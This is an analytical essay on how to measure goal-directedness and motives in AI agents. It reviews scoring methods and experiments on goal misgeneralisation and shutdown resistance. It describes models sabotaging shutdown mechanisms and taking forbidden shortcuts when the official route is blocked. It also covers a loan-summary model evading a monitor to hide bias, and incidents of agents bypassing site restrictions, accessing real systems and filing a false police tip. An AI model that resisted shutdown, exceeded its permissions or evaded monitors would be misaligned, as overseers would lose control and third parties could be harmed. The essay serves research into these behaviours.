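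Orseau and colleagues made the object follow various paths. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | about 300 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

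The roundabout path is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because it is longer, so there are more steps that the goal can help predict. The last row shows a limitation of comparing only two descriptions. Neither predicts random movement well, and the device description scores better only because its predictions are slightly less bad.

These results depend heavily on what the observer assumes. An observer who initially thought that only one object in a thousand was an agent would, after seeing the direct path, think the object about equally likely to be an agent or a device. On another path, the object heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. The odds that this object is an agent are about 700 trillion to 1 if agents can change their goals, but if they can't, the odds are about a trillion to 1 that it is a device.

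The result also depends on which goals and devices are on the lists. An object that followed the walls was classified as a device, but the four goals did not include "to stay near walls". Suppose an object moves right ten times along an empty row and reaches a balloon at the end. By the formulas above, its path has a probability of 1/286 for a device and at least 1/44 for an agent, so the odds favour an agent by at least 6.5 to 1. A ball rolled along the row would get the same result unless the observer gave extra weight to devices that keep going straight.

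Counting every computer program as a device creates a different problem, because some programs contain a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. Any agent can then be described as a device, and this description is only a fixed amount longer than its description as an agent. The odds in favour of an agent therefore can't rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for the time they take to compute their moves. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so everything might look like an agent, and they suggest handicapping the agents to compensate. The observer has to choose the size of the handicap. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested the method only in small grid worlds.

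### A noisy optimiser against chance

MacDermott and colleagues use pure chance as a simpler rival. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth −1.

Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. If the hypothesis were that the mouse always does what is best for it, one wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider optimisers of every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the hypothesis assumes as little as possible about the mouse apart from how well it does. For a single choice, this means maximising the entropy −Σ P(a) ln P(a) while holding the average utility Σ P(a)U(a) fixed.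 Setting the derivative to zero makes ln P(a) equal to βU(a) plus a constant, so

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

For this mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is 1/(1 + e^(−2β)). The best prediction is the one that matches its actual behaviour, so we set this to 0.9, which gives β = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, minus the same average for a coin toss:

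0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The score is in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that goes half the time scores 0.

The score measures the evidence that the mouse is optimising for cheese rather than moving at random. Ten choices by the 90% mouse typically multiply the odds that it is optimising by about e^3.7 ≈ 40. Scores add up over decisions, so only scores on the same task are comparable. For example, a mouse that makes the better choice in 60% of 100 such decisions scores 2.0, nearly three times as much as a perfect mouse that chooses once.

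A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they omit the sign for simplicity. Testing the claim that the mouse wants cheese requires the sign.

An agent can beat chance through habit alone. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that turned left out of habit would get the maximum score. But if its side were random, the same mouse would reach the cheese half the time and score 0.

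The score is also 0 for a goal that the mouse can't affect. If U is the same for both actions, exp(βU) cancels from the formula and each action has probability ½ whatever β is, so assuming that the mouse optimises U predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss. In inverse reinforcement learning, a goal only had to make the behaviour optimal, so indifference and goals beyond the agent's control fitted any behaviour. Here they score 0 because a goal has to predict the behaviour better than chance.

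### When the goal is unknown

If the mouse's goal is unknown, one can calculate the score for every utility function in some set and take the highest. Suppose there are three tunnels, with cheese at the end of the first, and the mouse uses the first two equally often and never the third. A utility function that depends only on cheese predicts probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, and scores just 0.06 nats. If utility can differ for each tunnel, the best function assigns equal utility to the first two and much lower utility to the third, and scores 0.41 nats. The cheese therefore explains little of the mouse's behaviour, and an investigator should check whether there is something unpleasant in the third tunnel.

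MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, so they usually score a policy on the results of its actions. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so we would learn very little from measuring its goal-directedness with respect to that text.

Even with this restriction, the goal with the highest score isn't always the true one. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff and varied the number of squares that counted as the goal.

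| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of trying. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the reward it was actually maximising. (In the first row, the search evidently failed to find the best function, which MacDermott and colleagues warn can happen.)

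The score also depends on what kind of mistakes the agent makes. When an agent in this grid moved at random one time in ten, its score for the true reward was 2.4, while the best utility function found scored 26.1. This is probably because the noisy optimiser rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

The measure is least useful when one effect leads to another, as when exercise causes weight loss and weight loss lengthens life. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an act affects a later result only through an earlier one, the earlier result scores at least as high. Weight loss will therefore score at least as high as longer life, even for somebody who exercises only to live longer. An experimenter still has to block the effects, as Compagno proposed, to find out which one is the person's goal.

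### Separating effort from ability

A low score may mean that the agent has another goal, but it may also mean that it is bad at pursuing this one, a problem that Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, raise about behavioural measures in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by first estimating what a model can do. They define its goal-directedness as

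(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result),

where each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In their simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. With four blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 but averages only 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A less capable model that also averages 16.2, but could do no better, scores 1.

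Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could achieve by first asking it only to find the height of one block and recording its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower, each time adding recorded errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that look tallest.

The other three tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model knows the heights and only has to name the best division. In another, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last combines all of this with measuring the blocks' heights.

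Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, generated a note that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers. If each block is measured once, a 9.5-centimetre block will look taller than a 10-centimetre one about 36% of the time. Measuring each block ten times reduces this to about 13%.

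Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. According to *GDM paper*, a short online commentary on these results, both scored above 95% and even GPT-4 scored above 70%, so the tasks leave little room to detect differences among more capable models. The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but not as far as its abilities allowed.

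A model that has goals can still get a low score. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. If so, the low score is evidence of a competing goal. The score can also be too high, because a model that makes as little effort on the small tasks as on the large ones will seem less able than it is, and so will appear to be doing its best.

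### Measurements on newer models

*Just Do It!?* (2025) measures another aspect of goal pursuit in AI agents that operate computers, namely how often they put the task ahead of feasibility, safety and reliability. The average across models, including GPT-5 and two Claude 4 models, was 80.8%. GPT-5 showed this tendency in 85.5% of cases and carried it through in 45.5%.

These figures justify caution in using such agents, but they don't compare the goal-directed explanation of the agents' behaviour with a rival explanation. A program that carried out each instruction whatever the consequences would also ignore whether a task was safe. To show that an agent was pursuing a result, an experimenter would have to change what the instructed action leads to and see whether the agent adapts.

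Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model's errors look like the steady pursuit of something unwanted or like noise. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's bias is how far its typical answer is from the correct one, and its variance is how much its answers scatter. Its *error-incoherence* is its variance divided by its total error. This is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if all its errors come from scatter. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents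 than like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

Whether inconsistent results show a lack of goal-directedness depends on which result is measured. A person who keeps her room at a steady temperature would seem incoherent to an observer who scored her on her heating bill. Similarly, a model whose results vary on a coding test may be steadily pursuing something the test doesn't record. Consistent errors don't prove that a model has a goal either, because a model with a false belief will give the same wrong answer every time.

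### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measurement partly because of how these measures treat odd cases. In one, the mouse's maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They say that MacDermott and colleagues' definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

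It doesn't, because the score in that maze is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true only in the sense that no behaviour in that maze is evidence of wanting cheese. The objection would work against a measure that divides the score by its maximum, as Everitt and colleagues' formula does, since 0/0 is undefined. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this formula might handle such cases better, but it is undefined whenever every action leads to the same result.

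The empty maze raises the same difficulty that Vulcan raised for earlier definitions. A mouse may search hard for cheese that isn't there, and its score for getting cheese will still be 0. An experimenter can deal with this by putting cheese in the maze on some days. She could also calculate the score from what the mouse believes about the maze, but she would then have to defend her account of its beliefs.

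In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the rule about goals an agent can't affect might not apply, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states, even though those states have the same utility. As MacDermott and colleagues state the rule, it covers only goals with no causal path from the agent's decisions. But their proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true here, so the score is 0. The mouse might score well on a different utility, such as one for entering the hole from the left, but that would test a different claim about what the mouse wants.

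In the last case, two mice can smell the cheese, watch each other and choose at the same time. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that each decision then depends on the other, which puts a loop in the causal graph, and that calculating what two rational mice would do soon becomes intractable. They are right about how fast that calculation grows, but measuring one mouse's goal-directedness doesn't require it. If each mouse reacts only to what the other did a moment ago, there is no loop, and an investigator can treat the second mouse's observed habits as part of the first one's environment.

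Leaving out the second mouse can be a serious mistake. Suppose the cheese is on the left, and a faster mouse follows ours in whichever direction it goes first. If our mouse goes left, the follower takes the cheese, but if our mouse goes right, it lures the follower away and can double back for the cheese. A mouse that goes right 90% of the time scores 0.37 whether or not the investigator includes the follower. But leaving out the follower makes β negative instead of positive, so the mouse seems to be avoiding the cheese when it is actually after it.

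MacDermott and colleagues' method compares the first mouse's behaviour with other ways it might have behaved. The second mouse, its rival, would have responded differently to each of these alternatives if it learns. The investigator then needs to know how the rival learns, or has to keep the rival's behaviour fixed during the test.

### What score would count against a goal?

A claim about the degree of goal-directedness can be tested only if it specifies a minimum score. Suppose somebody says that a mouse wants cheese, and the mouse goes towards the cheese in 52 of 100 trials, with the cheese on a random side each time. If the claim is that the mouse scores at least 0.1 nats per choice, it should go towards the cheese at least 72% of the time. A mouse with that success rate would go towards the cheese 52 times or fewer in less than one in ten thousand such experiments, so the result refutes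 the claim, provided that the mouse was hungry and could smell the cheese. If the claim is only that the mouse is goal-directed to some degree, no finite number of trials could refute it, because the true rate could always be 50.1%.

No measure supplies the minimum score needed to support a claim of goal-directedness. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something has agency depends on arbitrary commitments, including what to count as meaningful pursuit of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly think a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. The goals, rivals and thresholds do depend on the investigator's choices. But once she has fixed these and chosen the environment, two people with the same records will calculate the same score, which may be too low for the claim they are testing. She should therefore announce the threshold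 before the experiment, for the same reason that she should fix the list of admissible goals.

The choice of threshold needn't be arbitrary either, if someone will act on the result. Suppose an engineer suspects that an intruder is probing a network. If ignoring a real intruder is 100 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, she should investigate whenever the probability of an intruder is above 1/101, or about 1%. A prosecutor with the same logs should demand far stronger evidence, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than investigating a false alarm.

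## What did tests of the purposes attributed to AI systems find?

Fixing a threshold in advance is useful because people see goals on very little evidence. In 1995 the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-old infants an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a block. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed the small circle either making the same jump or going straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so they had apparently expected the circle to take the shortest route to its goal. Infants who had first seen the same jump with the block out of the way did not look longer at the jump.

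The infants used quite a good test. They expected the circle to change its path once the obstacle had gone, much as William James would have expected of Romeo. But the circle had no goal, and the infants could not have learned that from the film. Adults are just as ready to see goals in AI systems, which also write about their own reasons in the first person.

### A coin at the end of every level

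In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level full of pits and monsters. AI agents learn to play it by trial and error, and their only reward is ten points for touching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. Trained agents reach it reliably, and an observer would say they are trying to reach the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (released in 2021, published in 2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents trained on the video game CoinRun were seeking its coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agents still cleared the pits and avoided the monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This refutes the claim that they were simply seeking the coin. Because they still handled the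 obstacles well, a defender of the claim could not easily reply that the new levels had confused them.

The agents sometimes collected the coin, but this does not show that they valued it, because an agent with no interest in coins will also touch one that lies in its path. A fair test would compare how often the agents collect the coin with how often they cross the same spot in the same levels without a coin.

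The result supports two explanations equally well, that the agents had the goal of reaching the end of the level and that they merely had a habit of running right. A reversed level, in which the agent starts on the right and the coin lies at the left-hand end, would distinguish between these explanations.

| Supposed explanation | Coin halfway along | Reversed level |
|---|---|---|
| To get the coin | takes the coin | goes left |
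| To reach the end of the level | runs past it | goes left |
| A habit of running right | runs past it | tries to go right |

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agents collected the coin much more often when as few as 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. The designers rewarded collecting the coin in every case, so knowing the reward was not enough to know what the agents would pursue. Rosenblueth and Wiener made the same point about weapons in 1950.

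### Staying on, or finishing the job?

The best-known dispute about a language model's purpose concerns shutdown. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, of the research group Palisade, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down (a journal published the paper in 2026). The models were working through arithmetic problems when a message warned them that their machine would shut down before they could submit their answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that some models sabotaged the mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

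Many people took a model's prevention of its own shutdown as evidence of self-preservation. But preventing the shutdown both kept the model running and let it finish the task. To separate these effects, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the experiment and counted how often it complied immediately.

| Version | Complied at once |
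|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing it comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

(They counted any delay as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.)

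The last row is the clearest test of self-preservation. Shutting the model down after it has finished the task still ends its run, but there is no longer any work to protect. A model that resisted in order to keep running should resist here too. Gemini never did in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance is very probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

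The warning about replacement is weaker evidence than it looks. It raised the stakes for a model that wanted to survive, but the researchers added it to the clarified instructions, under which Gemini already complied every time. This test would not have revealed a mild preference for survival that Gemini subordinated to clear orders. Adding the warning to the less explicit instructions, under which 16% of runs failed, would have been more informative because the failure rate would have had room to rise.

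The results of clarifying the instructions are consistent with two explanations. Gemini may have misunderstood which instruction had priority. Or it may have understood, but had such a strong tendency to finish its task that it gave way only to a more forceful order. Its written reasoning suggests another possibility, that it thought the shutdown was part of the puzzle. It raised this idea in 89% of the failed runs in which the instructions had said to allow a shutdown. To distinguish misunderstanding from a tendency to finish the task, an experimenter could ask the model beforehand which instruction has priority. If it answered correctly and still resisted shutdown, unclear instructions would not explain its behaviour.

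Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that they too thought a drive to complete the task explained much of the resistance. They disagreed about how fully better instructions solve the problem, because the same clarified wording had not removed resistance in every model they tried. They also pointed out that a long enough search can find a prompt that eliminates almost any behaviour. A long search can also find a prompt that produces the behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports the criticism that researchers find worrying behaviour by deliberately looking for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unknown.

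A small replication supports the main finding. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, ran o4-mini in Palisade's environment 100 times with each set of instructions. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's original prompt, compared with the 23.4% Palisade reported, and in no runs with the DeepMind wording. With no cases in 100 runs, the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

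### Orders that the model can verify

A model may ignore an order to stop only because the source of the order is uncertain. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that uncertainty in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents doing programming tasks and presented the results to seven recent models. Each model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator. The study used two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and a collection of real sessions with software developers, SWE-chat, and produced 63,000 responses.

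The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In an earlier round, the same requests had arrived as unsigned plain text. The table shows non-compliance rates on Terminal-Bench for four of the models.

| Model | Plain text | With a signature to check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% |
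| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% |

The other three models also complied more often when they could check whether the order was genuine. A model whose goal was to keep running would have as much reason to resist a genuine order as a doubtful one, so this increase suggests that much of the earlier resistance came from doubt about the order. Such doubt can be useful. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen, which had often ignored the real ones, obeyed none.

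Doubt about whether the request to stop was genuine can't explain every failure, because some models verified the request and still carried on. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the signature check had succeeded. In one case, Kimi confirmed the order but postponed stopping, on the grounds that its fix was finished but not yet submitted. However, in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that Biyani and colleagues annotated, the model agreed to stop without asking for a delay but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a slip than deliberate resistance.

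The models often gave reasons for not complying, such as that the request looked suspicious or that the task came first. Biyani and colleagues warn that these statements don't establish a motive. Comparing their six versions of the request gives better evidence. One version said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes, so finishing was pointless. It produced the least resistance in all three sets of tasks, as one would expect if the models had been trying to complete their work. However, the versions differed in other ways too. On SWE-chat, non-compliance was almost as low (0.4% against 0.3%) with an emergency order from a human overseer, which left the task as worthwhile as before. An experimenter could settle this by keeping the wording the same and changing only whether anyone still wanted the work.

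Later requests raised non-compliance in one test and lowered it in another, so a single explanation for "shutdown resistance" would not fit both results. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of the record to 1.2% for those near the end, and responses to later requests more often mentioned that the work was almost done. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it no longer treated the requests as suspicious.

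Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models would resist shutdown for the sake of a task they had just been given. An agent that had acquired a lasting goal in training might behave differently. An agent that could prevent the shutdown order from being sent might too, and the study would score it as perfectly obedient if it talked its operator out of ever giving the order.

### Shortcuts that stop being useful

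In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) report the most direct test of whether models act for the sake of their tasks. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service was running out of money, and the agent could either economise and ask for more or take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, with 210 runs per version across all tasks and models. The counts below are either reported in the paper or calculated from the differences it reports.

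| Version | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Of the two versions that permit the shortcut, only one makes it useful for the task. Making it useless cut the number of runs in which a model took it from 17 to 1. This is Compagno's interference applied to AI agents, and it comes close to meeting Larry Wright's definition, since the behaviour occurred because it tended to bring about a result. Compagno and Zennaro tried out their structural final models on simulated agents. In this experiment, the experimenters wrote the environments, so they already knew what each action would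 lead to and could remove one effect without a formal model.

Blocking the official route had an even larger effect, which again suggests that the models took the shortcut in order to finish. In 74 of the 83 cases where it was clear from the records that a model had used a shortcut for its task, the model had tried the official route first. But even with that route blocked, the models didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, reported that the budget was still short and left the task incomplete. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the study's 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none, so the claim that "AI models" break rules to complete their tasks is too broad.

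The results for high stakes are harder to interpret. The models did not take more shortcuts when success was critical, although a model that cares about success might be expected to. But with only four cases to start from, the study could easily have missed a doubling in shortcuts. The experiment also doesn't show why finishing mattered, because the models might have been aiming for the completed task, the user's approval or a good score, and the shortcut served all of these equally well.

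### Apes, dogs and characters in a story

Critics think that research on AI motives has inferred purposes from behaviour too quickly. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming in AI systems with the ape-language research of the 1970s. According to Gupta and colleagues, Summerfield's group argued that both relied on anecdotes, attributed human traits too freely and used mental terms without justification.

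The ape research shows how this can happen. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have been commenting on some water and then on a bird, and we can't tell which from one occasion. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied videos of the lessons and found that the teachers had often made the same signs just before Nim did.

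The parallel only partly fits the shutdown experiments. The unclear instructions, like the teachers' hands, were a cue that observers overlooked. But other people could reproduce Palisade's finding at similar rates, so it was more than an anecdote. The behaviour was real, although the purpose people attributed to it was doubtful.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss the same problem for deception, using a scale borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs *because of* what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and only this last kind of deception is strategic. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. The owner can test this by looking sceptical.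 If the dog keeps whining, it is probably not trying to change the owner's mind.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another model, which made the decisions. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned this to conceal its bias, or it may just have acquired a reflex of writing more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow setting, but would want more experiments before deciding.

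Such questions are harder to answer for language models than for animals, partly because models readily play characters. A model that lies when a prompt casts it as a dishonest salesman may be trying to mislead someone, or it may be following an instruction to write dialogue. Researchers studying opossums don't have to consider that second possibility. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest. Adams and Dickinson could assume that their rats' dislike of the pellets would last from one day to the next, but someone who rewrites a prompt to test a model's goal may also change its beliefs.

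In other respects a model is much easier to study than a rat. An experimenter can put the model back in exactly the same situation a thousand times and change one sentence, which is impossible with a rat because it learns from every test. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, add that many motives can lead to the same action, so the environment has to rule some of them out. *Instrumental Choices* followed their design principles.

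### How much evidence does a claim about motives need?

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some harmful effect, such as misleading people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions that test other explanations. They think papers often present behavioural evidence but describe it in words, such as "deception" or "self-preservation", that readers take as a causal-mechanistic claim.

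By this standard, the original shutdown results are behavioural evidence. The DeepMind experiments are causal evidence, though only for the modest claim that unclear priorities and unfinished work account for much of the resistance to shutdown in this environment. Researchers don't have to establish the levels in order, since they can show what causes a behaviour without first showing that it does any damage.

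Measured rates of misalignment can also depend on how answers are graded. Some models, after training on a narrow set of bad examples, give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Other language models usually grade these answers. Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers in several ways, changing the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A finding that one model is three times as misaligned as another could therefore come entirely from differences in grading.

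They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 5% is therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired a malicious purpose, since any unusual training may produce it. This result doesn't account for the higher rates that others have found after training on harmful material.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

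Anthropic withdrew a claim about what one of its models believed. In July 2026, it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Anthropic first concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation, as Claude often wrote in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

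Researchers restarted the models from various points in the records, with edited evidence. If Claude Mythos 5 had acted only because it believed the targets were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have made it stop. In most of these tests, these signs made little difference, although the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

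These experiments separate beliefs from goals better than any reading of the records could. They suggest that Opus 4.7's mistaken assumption was an important cause of what it did, and that Mythos 5's stated belief explains less than it seemed to. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as reckless in pursuing its task and biased in reading the evidence. The claim of recklessness is well supported. To test for bias, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. But the copies presumably hadn't seen the earlier statement that there was no internet access, which was a reason to suspect a simulation. A better comparison would keep that statement and remove only the task that gave the model something to gain.

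Restarting a model also shows that a single record can be misleading. A third model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, which looks like evidence of concern for others, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic's researchers restarted it from points in the same record.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude, including exploiting software flaws, submitting forms and getting round restrictions on public data. The company judged their real-world impact to be minimal (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, 2026). According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from completing its task,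 it finds a way round it.

That description fits the results on shutdown and shortcuts, but the incidents don't test it against many alternatives. In one case, Mythos 5 needed figures from a state agency's database and obtained them without paying the usual fee. Doing so got it the data, saved money and evaded a restriction. Like the customer at the coffee machine, it could have acted for any of these effects, though getting the data is by far the most plausible. Somebody could check by offering the same data through a free official route. A model whose only goal was the data would have no reason to avoid that route.

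In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted several forms despite being told to stop before the final step. Search Engine Journal reports that the model was expecting another confirmation page. If so, it was acting on a false belief rather than defying the instruction, and a clear notice that the next click would be final should have stopped it.

The case that attracted most attention also involved Haiku 4.5, which sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Anthropic interprets the tip as sample content, not an attempt to deceive anyone. In the tip, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Haiku 4.5 asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but it left the fields for a name and contact details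 empty. This offers some support for Anthropic's interpretation, because somebody who wanted the police to follow up would probably have filled them in. But anonymous hoaxers leave them empty too, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A better test would be to give Haiku 4.5 the same task many times, with a notice on some of the pages that police officers read every tip. The notice could help distinguish the two explanations because strategic deception, in Smith and colleagues' sense, depends on what the reader will believe, and writing sample text doesn't.

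### Does the motive matter?

The Philadelphia police received a fabricated report about a murder, whatever Haiku 4.5 was trying to do. The department said that its own safeguards had limited the damage but did not make the incident less serious. One can argue that dangerous behaviour calls for action regardless of its motive, and that waiting for proof would be reckless. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence once helped to delay the regulation of tobacco. They also accept that evidence of behaviour alone can justify monitoring a model, investigating it further and reporting incidents, but they reject describing an uncertain motive as if it were settled.

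That seems right, and it agrees with the earlier example of the engineer who investigates a possible intruder at odds of one in a hundred. But an engineer also has to decide what to do next, and that often depends on the motive. UK AISI gives the example of a model that deletes important material. If the cause was two conflicting instructions, rewriting them should fix the problem. If the model was deliberately working against its users, clearer instructions might change nothing, or might only teach it to be more careful. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on telling malign motives from confusion, therefore starts its investigations by listing possible causes to test.

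The same applies to the false tip. Haiku 4.5's instructions told it not to log in anywhere or share personal information, but didn't forbid submitting forms. If it was only producing sample text, adding a rule against submitting forms should prevent most such tips, apart from accidental ones. If it was trying to mislead the police, it might respond to the rule by looking for another way to reach them.

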